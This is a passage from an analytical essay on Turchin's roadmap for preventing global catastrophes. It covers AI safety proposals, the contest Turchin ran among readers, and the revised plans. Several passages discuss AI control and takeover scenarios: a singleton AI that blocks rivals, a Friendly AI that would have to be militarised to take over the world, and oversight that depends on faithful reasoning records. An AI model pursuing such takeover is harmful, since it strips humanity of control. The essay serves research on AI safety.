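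The AI constitution would begin with existing law, on the reasoning that creating an AI that broke the law would be a crime. It would also include a set of rules far more complex than the writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, partly because an AI might take a short list of commands too literally. A specialized AI would then look for ways the rules could go wrong in practice, using something like mathematical proof. But existing law has gaps, and it was written for people, who can't copy themselves or work a thousand times faster than a judge.

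Anthropic now uses something similar, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for its general-access Claude models. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training and has moved from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles, but has kept some hard constraints. One is that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026). Turchin's constitution was closer to a legal code that another AI would check in advance. The similarity is not evidence that Anthropic got the idea from him.

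With value learning, an AI would work out what people value instead of receiving a list of values. The difficulty is choosing what it should learn from. Turchin and Denkenberger gave the example of an AI that learns human values from the most popular television series, which at the time was *Game of Thrones*, and builds a "paradise" that would be hell.

An AI built from a human mind, for example by scanning a person's brain into a computer, would start with human values but also with human faults. Yampolskiy counted uploading an unvetted person as a design mistake, because the upload would probably have all the usual human greed and envy, amplified by much greater power.

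The multilevel design uses several of these methods together. Turchin did not think that several weak methods become strong when people simply add them up. He wanted each to protect a different side, as society does with a child, who learns from example and from rules, comes to understand why the rules matter, and knows that the neighbors and the police are watching. The AI would have these layers:

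- a core of rules that it cannot change
- an emulation of a human mind, which makes the high-level decisions
- narrow "Tool AIs", which carry out complex tasks
- a second, independent emulation, which acts as a conscience and checks whether the decisions are ethical
- a virtual reality with several levels, in which the system tests decisions before acting on them
- a limit on self-improvement, so that the system might have an IQ of 300 but never a million.

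If this system had to stop a pandemic, the first emulation might choose a quarantine, and the Tool AIs would work out where to impose it. The conscience could object if the plan left a city without food, and the virtual test might show that people would flee before the quarantine began. The core rules could forbid killing the infected, whatever the other parts decided.

The design's weak point is that its layers may not be independent. If the makers copied both emulations from the same person, the conscience would probably have the same blind spots as the mind it was checking. The design also depends on emulating a human mind, which nobody knew how to do. Turchin kept working on layered protection, and in December 2017 the account turchin posted a separate map of "levels of defence" in AI safety.

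Turchin would have limited this AI to preventing global risks, death, war and violence. He thought preventing suffering was too ethically delicate to entrust to it and wanted to leave that to conventional methods. On the main roadmap, by contrast, Friendly AI eliminates suffering too. The multilevel design is closer to Goertzel's AI Nanny.

### Entries that conflict

Turchin collected the safeguards from many authors, and some of the safeguards conflict. One is to use opaque architectures, presumably because an AI that can't understand its own workings would find it hard to improve them. Another is to keep a readable record of the AI's thoughts, so that people can see what it is planning. But anything that makes the AI easier for people to understand could also help it understand itself.

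It is possible to have some of both. Today's language models are neural networks whose inner workings are hard to interpret, but many of them write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This resembles the record Turchin calls for in his entry, though again the resemblance is not evidence of influence. Such a record helps only as long as it matches what the model is doing. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduces its report, drawing on 25 expert interviews, on how people oversee AI systems now and how that oversight might get worse.

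### Making every AI safe

Most of the safeguards on the 2015 map apply only to a single AI, a limitation that its categories don't show. A perfect constitution, for example, makes one AI safe but does nothing about an AI that somebody else builds without one. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) introduced a new classification based on this limitation, in which local solutions affect a single AI and global solutions affect every AI on Earth. By this standard, most of the proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey are local.

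The paper sorts the global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many advanced AIs there would eventually be:

- **No AI.** Governments ban it or restrict something it needs. The authors counted about 200 factories that make computer chips and thought that closing them might slow progress drastically, but enough computers might already exist. A United Nations agency strong enough to enforce a ban would in effect be a world government.
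- **One AI.** The first superintelligent AI prevents anyone from creating another. The danger is that this gives people a reason to turn AI into a weapon.
- **Many AIs.** A network of them acts as a police force and stops any rogue AI from taking over.
- **Humans inside AI.** People enhance themselves with technology and become part of the system, or control it from within.

A local solution can become global if countries agree to adopt it, or if the first AI that uses it becomes a singleton. The second route is easier if the first project is far ahead, because its members would have more time to work on safety. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, an earlier draft of the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger thought Google might be one or two years ahead of its competitors. This is hard to reconcile with their other estimate, in which a new AI appears every seven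 days. With a lead of a year or two, Google might have time to make its AI safe before anyone caught up, but with a lead of a week, it would have to solve the problem beforehand, as would everyone else.

Turchin and colleagues suggested two approaches that might be safe to extend to the whole world: teams of people and AIs, and the AI researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to provide superintelligence as a collection of services. Which would be better depended partly on how fast AI progressed.

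## How readers responded and how the roadmap changed by 2018

### The contest

When Turchin posted the roadmap in June 2015, he also announced a contest, which he called an experiment in "reverse crowdfunding". He promised $50 to anyone who suggested a way of preventing extinction that wasn't already on the chart. He set aside $500 of his own money for prizes and kept the contest open until the end of the year. An idea had to be new, rational and consistent with modern science. If several people had the same idea, the first to post it would win.

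One reader suggested reducing conflict, for instance by making meditation more enjoyable, and improving translation or the world's English. Turchin offered two prizes, but the reader gave one back after deciding that a shared language might lead to a harmful monoculture. Another reader won $50 for suggesting that the chart use "resilient" instead of "robust". The reader preferred "resilient" because a resilient system keeps working by adapting, while a robust one keeps working without changing much.

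During the contest, Turchin wrote that he had already spent his prize budget twice. He saw that his position was awkward, since he wanted as many ideas as possible for the chart but had to pay for them. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, he gave a final count of 21 ideas added from LessWrong and other social networks. At $50 each, they would have cost $1,050, which fits his remark, though he may not have paid for all of them.

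Several suggestions from the thread are recognizable in Turchin's 2017 chart:

| Suggestion | Turchin's response | Entry in the 2017 chart |
|---|---|---|
| Bury dangerous research under paperwork | Prize | "Piles of bureaucracy" |
| Teach children about existential risks from the age of five | Prize | Education in schools |
| Execute people who cause a catastrophe, along with their families | Prize for a milder version | International law on existential risks |
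| Produce vaccines faster and detect outbreaks earlier | Liked it, but had overspent | Rapid production of vaccines, quick detection of threats |
| Buy up the world's nuclear material | Rejected, because people can extract uranium from seawater | None |
| Build a second moon | Rejected, because it had no clear advantage over the real one | None |

The proposal for executions became milder. Turchin first objected that anyone who caused such a catastrophe would die in it anyway, along with their family, so the threat of execution would not deter them further. The reader replied that a government could immunize the scientists who made its biological weapon. Turchin then settled on a law that would jail people for raising the risk of extinction, "consciously or unconsciously". Punishing people who raised the risk unconsciously would make criminals of researchers who had made honest mistakes,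 and might give them a reason to hide those mistakes.

### How a comment became Plan A1.2

The most important addition to the roadmap began as a reader's criticism. The reader who wanted "resilient" also listed ways large systems tend to go wrong, such as escalation and the overuse of shared resources. Turchin replied that he didn't know how to fix such problems without control of most of the world, which led back to Plan A1. The reader thought the idea of needing to control the world was extremely dangerous, and asked how local communities could get better at facing the risks.

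The two then discussed whether risk control could work without a central authority, as bitcoin works without a central bank. Local police might deal with terrorists, local health authorities with outbreaks, and specialists might monitor colleagues in their own field. The reader thought scientists anywhere could work out what was dangerous, but stopping people from doing it would probably still take a central power. Something like a better version of the hacker group Anonymous might keep that power from becoming a threat. Turchin added David Brin's idea of a transparent society, in which volunteers would search the web and video feeds for terrorists.

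Nearly all of this is in the 2017 chart's box for Plan A1.2, including "mutual control in professional space". But Turchin had made decentralized monitoring a separate plan and given it the same estimated 10% chance of success as international control, even though the reader had argued that a network without a center could do only half the job. By 2018 he agreed that weak enforcement was the main problem with decentralized monitoring, and he wanted to combine it with international cooperation. This answers the reader's point about enforcement but does less to address the original worry about world control, since he still expected every version of Plan A to end in a global control system.

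### Other criticisms

One reader thought newcomers would get more out of the chart if most of its entries linked to explanatory papers or pages. Turchin was already writing an explanation of 40 to 50 pages, which he had published by the time of his 2016 guide. The 2017 chart has only three links, one to his own map of refuges. The same reader caught a misprint in the suggestion that we "prey" to the owners of the simulation. Turchin corrected it, but "Prey" still appears in another box of the 2017 version.

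This reader also complained that parts of the chart, especially Plan A1, included things that would be good or cool but had no clear connection to extinction, giving planetary mining as an example. Turchin said he had added it for people who see the exhaustion of oil and other resources as the main risk, and that he didn't believe in space mining without nanotechnology. The medium-resolution chart of 2017 omits planetary mining, but the complaint still applies to entries such as "Art" and the demise of capitalism. An author who wants to include every idea will find these hard to refuse, since somebody can usually think of an indirect way they might help.

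The reader who prompted Plan A1.2 wanted a more fundamental change. The chart started from risks and plans that people already knew about or found exciting, but there were probably others that nobody had thought of. The reader thought it better to start from the ways systems fail, and to show the new dangers that each plan could create. For example, a plan to create a more capable species to look after humanity could end with that species competing with us.

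Turchin replied that he was listing all known ideas to escape availability bias, and that the red boxes under Plan A1 already showed some of the risks created by the plans. But even a complete list of known ideas includes only what people have thought of. He conceded that a systems approach, or a tree of scenarios, might produce a completely different map. He gave a better reply in his 2018 paper, where he said that general measures such as bunkers or a beneficial AI might help even against unknown risks. People who deal with risks one at a time can never be sure they have covered them all.

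The thread also includes objections to the contest itself, including that money motivates repetitive work but hinders insight, and that Turchin should collect the obvious ideas for free before paying for any. One participant admitted posting twice before reading the whole chart. A single comment offered eight "new ideas", including drones to repair the ozone layer and a plan to push Mars into a more habitable orbit, and Turchin offered a prize for one of them. The rules encouraged this, because a winner only had to find something the chart lacked, and better wording earned as much as a new line of defense. Turchin doesn't seem to have offered a prize for decentralized monitoring, the idea that changed the chart most.

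Turchin's argument against prediction markets also applied to his own prize contest. One reader had proposed markets in which people would bet on severe disasters, and the prices would show which ones to prepare for. A second reader doubted that this could work for rare events. If the true probability was 0.5% and 3% of the participants were joking or expected the Rapture, the noise would hide the signal. A third replied that a market doesn't just count votes, because traders can bet against a price they consider wrong. The second reader conceded this but still doubted that enough serious people would take part. Turchin rejected the markets because he thought most people have strange ideas about existential risks and those ideas would dominate. Yet he compared his prizes to such a market, as another way to buy the wisdom of the crowd. The contest did have a protection that a market would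 lack, because he chose the winners.

### The dates

A reader advised Turchin against giving specific dates because they conveyed false confidence. AI in particular might arrive much sooner or much later than he assumed, with large effects on everything else. The reader suggested grouping projects by how much had to happen first, from work that could start immediately to goals that needed unpredictable advances. Turchin called the point about dates "really important" and the suggestion inspiring. He had already partly replaced the timeline with numbered steps, an idea for which another reader had won a prize. But the 2017 chart still has dates for steps 3 and 4, and step 3, the low-tech measures, runs from 2025 to 2050. He first listed the steps without dates in the 2018 paper.

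Turchin's assumption of strong AI around 2050 now looks late. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project shortened its forecasts slightly further in its next update.

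Replacing software engineers is a narrower achievement than what Turchin meant by strong AI, so the dates aren't directly comparable. But if strong AI followed by 2030, step 3 would last only five years instead of 25. It is hard to see how anyone could build a much stronger United Nations, with its own inspectors and agencies, in that time.

Turchin seems to have been less committed to 2050 than the chart implies. When a reader proposed paying very intelligent people to donate sperm and eggs, to raise a generation of geniuses who might save the world, he answered that this could work if a catastrophe were 200 or 300 years away. For a timescale of 10 to 50 years, he preferred to find clever students and pay them to work on the risks.

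### How much notice the roadmap got

The related maps received modest scores on LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down. The immortality roadmap had 21 points, the maps of extinction risks and AGI failures had 15 each, and the map of AI safeguards had 14. The maps of the Doomsday argument and digital immortality had 11 each, and the map of simulations had 10. The map of "levels of defence" in AI safety, which the account turchin posted in December 2017, had only 3. The main roadmap attracted a long discussion, but readers could earn $50 with a comment, so the thread's length is weak evidence of interest.

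Few other people seem to have built on the main roadmap. LessWrong lists eleven posts that link to it, and ten of them are about Turchin's own maps and papers. The eleventh is Ryan Carey's *Improving long-run civilisational robustness*, from May 2016. Yampolskiy's taxonomy of dangerous AI cited Turchin, but for his work on how AI could fail.

One reader who discussed potatoes and nuclear winter with Turchin on the Effective Altruism Forum was very probably David Denkenberger, who later wrote several papers with him. The reader mentioned the findings of a book "we" had written, and Denkenberger's forum profile lists *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, which he wrote with J. M. Pearce. Turchin promised to add alternative foods to the roadmap, and the 2017 chart lists independent food production with Denkenberger's name, misspelled, beside it.

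Carey's post had also named Denkenberger as one of the main authors on shelters, according to *David C Denkenberger on Food Production after a Sun Obscuring Disaster* (2017), a LessWrong post that proposed inviting him to answer questions. In that post's discussion, Denkenberger wrote that he was concerned about AI risk and had been working with Turchin. It isn't clear whether the exchange about potatoes started their collaboration.

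### The revised plans

By 2017 Turchin had rearranged the plans:

| Plan | 2016 guide | 2017 chart |
|---|---|---|
| International control | A1.1 | A1.1, under "Peaceful integration" |
| Decentralized monitoring | A1.2 | A1.2, under "Peaceful integration" |
| Friendly AI | A2 | A2.1, under "World takeover and strong global control" |
| Non-global solutions | No separate plan | A3 |
| Resilience | A3 | B1 |
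| Space colonization | A4 | B2 |
| Shelters | B | B3 |

Turchin gave his reasons in the 2018 paper, which he announced with a new version of the chart on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog on 24 December 2018. He wrote that Plan A could be either the most effective plan or the one closest to the root cause of the problem. He chose the second option because if that plan fails, there is still a chance to try the next. With global warming, for example, Plan A is to emit less carbon, Plan B is to remove carbon from the atmosphere, and Plan C is to dim the sunlight with aerosols. Resilience and space colonies mostly deal with the consequences of a catastrophe, so by this rule they belong in Plan B with the shelters.

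Some measures are hard to place this way. Quarantine starts after an outbreak, but the 2018 table lists it under Plan A3. Turchin describes attempts to limit the size of a catastrophe as an intermediate step in one passage, but in another he treats them as part of resilience, and therefore of Plan B.

His climate example also raises a problem for the advice to prepare every plan at once. Plan B might be much easier than Plan A, cutting emissions, which requires many countries to cooperate. But Turchin thought adopting Plan B would mean abandoning Plan A, and that even discussing it discourages people from cutting emissions. He didn't explain why shelters or space colonies wouldn't have the same effect on efforts to prevent extinction.

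In 2018 Turchin divided the ways of controlling global risks into peaceful and revolutionary ones, and considered the revolutionary ones riskier from the start. He moved Friendly AI into the revolutionary group, alongside a totalitarian government that comes to power through a world war. He argued that the AI would have to be a military AI at some stage to take over the world. Even an AI with good goals could therefore start a war, because other countries would have reason to resist it before they knew its goals.

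The new Plan A3 in the 2017 chart includes "Create AI soon", which Turchin marked "(bad plan?)". The argument is that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and faster technology would shorten it. But the Friendly AI row on the same chart includes slowing down other AI projects, so the two plans conflict unless the friendly project is the only one that speeds up. The 2018 table lists only "Technological speed-up", without the question mark.

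### Comparing the plans

A plan's position on the chart doesn't settle whether it is worth carrying out. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin proposed to measure a plan by how much it changes the total probability of a global catastrophe for each dollar spent. The estimate would depend on:

- the chance that the plan succeeds if people carry it out
- its opportunity cost, meaning the chance that it stops other plans from working, as giving up technology would stop space colonization
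- its collateral risk, meaning the chance that the plan itself causes a catastrophe, as when a world government turns into a reckless dictatorship.

He also listed the lives lost along the way, the time and money required, benefits such as preventing smaller disasters, and the strength of the evidence that the plan is needed and would work. Since these factors affect what decision-makers choose, he suggested combining them into a probability that the plan goes ahead.

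Turchin gave no formula, but a simple version would be

benefit = q × (s − o − r)

where q is the chance that the plan goes ahead, s its chance of success, o its opportunity cost and r its collateral risk. Suppose one version of Plan A has a 10% chance of success, and a shelter has a 1% chance and no harmful side effects. If they cost the same and are equally likely to go ahead, the shelter is the better choice once o and r for Plan A add up to more than 9 percentage points.

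Turchin made a similar point without numbers. He thought nuclear submarines would add no new risks, so Plan B might be more cost-effective than Plan A in some situations. This is hard to reconcile with his statement earlier in the paper that the order from causes to consequences is also the order of expected utility. He also did not estimate the opportunity cost or collateral risk of any plan. Costs can also vary enormously within one plan. He and Green had divided the submarine project into eight stages that cost from $1 million to $100 billion and take 5 to 30 years to prepare.

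The paper has new success estimates, under the same conditions as in 2016: 10% for "some version of Plan A", 1% for Plan B and less than 0.01% for Plan C. It isn't clear whether the 10% applies to each version of Plan A or to all of them together. In 2016, three versions had 10% each, which comes to about 27% if they are independent. If 10% is now the total, Plans A and B together have only about an 11% chance of success, and would reduce a 50% risk to about 45%. Turchin mentioned no reason for such a large drop, so he probably meant 10% for each version.

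### The combination Turchin preferred

Turchin described three ways to choose among the plans. People could put everything into one, as Yudkowsky would with Friendly AI, work on all of them independently, or pick plans that help each other. His example of the third approach was Musk's projects. OpenAI and Neuralink's brain implants belong to Plan A, a Mars colony of a million people is Plan B, and the disk of data about humanity carried on the first Falcon Heavy rocket is a small contribution to Plan C. Turchin liked that these projects shared money and technology, but he thought a Mars colony would be fragile and expensive and would protect against few risks. He also thought the data would be safer on the Moon.

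Turchin's preferred Plan A starts with raising awareness of global risks, in the hope of international cooperation, and with decentralized monitoring. A "super UN" based on world democracy might come next, with a mandate to deal with global problems. It would later get an AI Nanny, a narrow system for surveillance and prediction that could not improve itself. For Plan B he chose submarines, remote islands and bunkers, and later self-replicating robots to explore and terraform the solar system. For Plan C, people would bury engraved metal disks and frozen DNA near the Moon's poles and mark the place with beacons lasting tens of millions of years.

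The weak point in Plan A is the order of events. Turchin considered AI the biggest existential risk and international cooperation ineffective against it, yet in his sequence the Nanny arrives only after the cooperation has succeeded. That might be soon enough if strong AI is decades away. If strong AI arrives by 2030, somebody could build a dangerous one before there is a super UN to run the Nanny. His advice on timing doesn't resolve this. He thought international control was better for short time horizons or a stagnating future, and AI better for an "exponentially exploding future", but strong AI by 2030 would mean both a short horizon and very fast change, so the advice would support both options.

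Turchin wrote in 2018 that the international community had accepted no prevention plan and that there was no consensus on how to carry one out or pay for it. This is part of what he meant by admitting that the plan "has no agent". The problem is worst for the super UN, because only governments can give a world body its mandate, while individuals can raise awareness and a company can build rockets.
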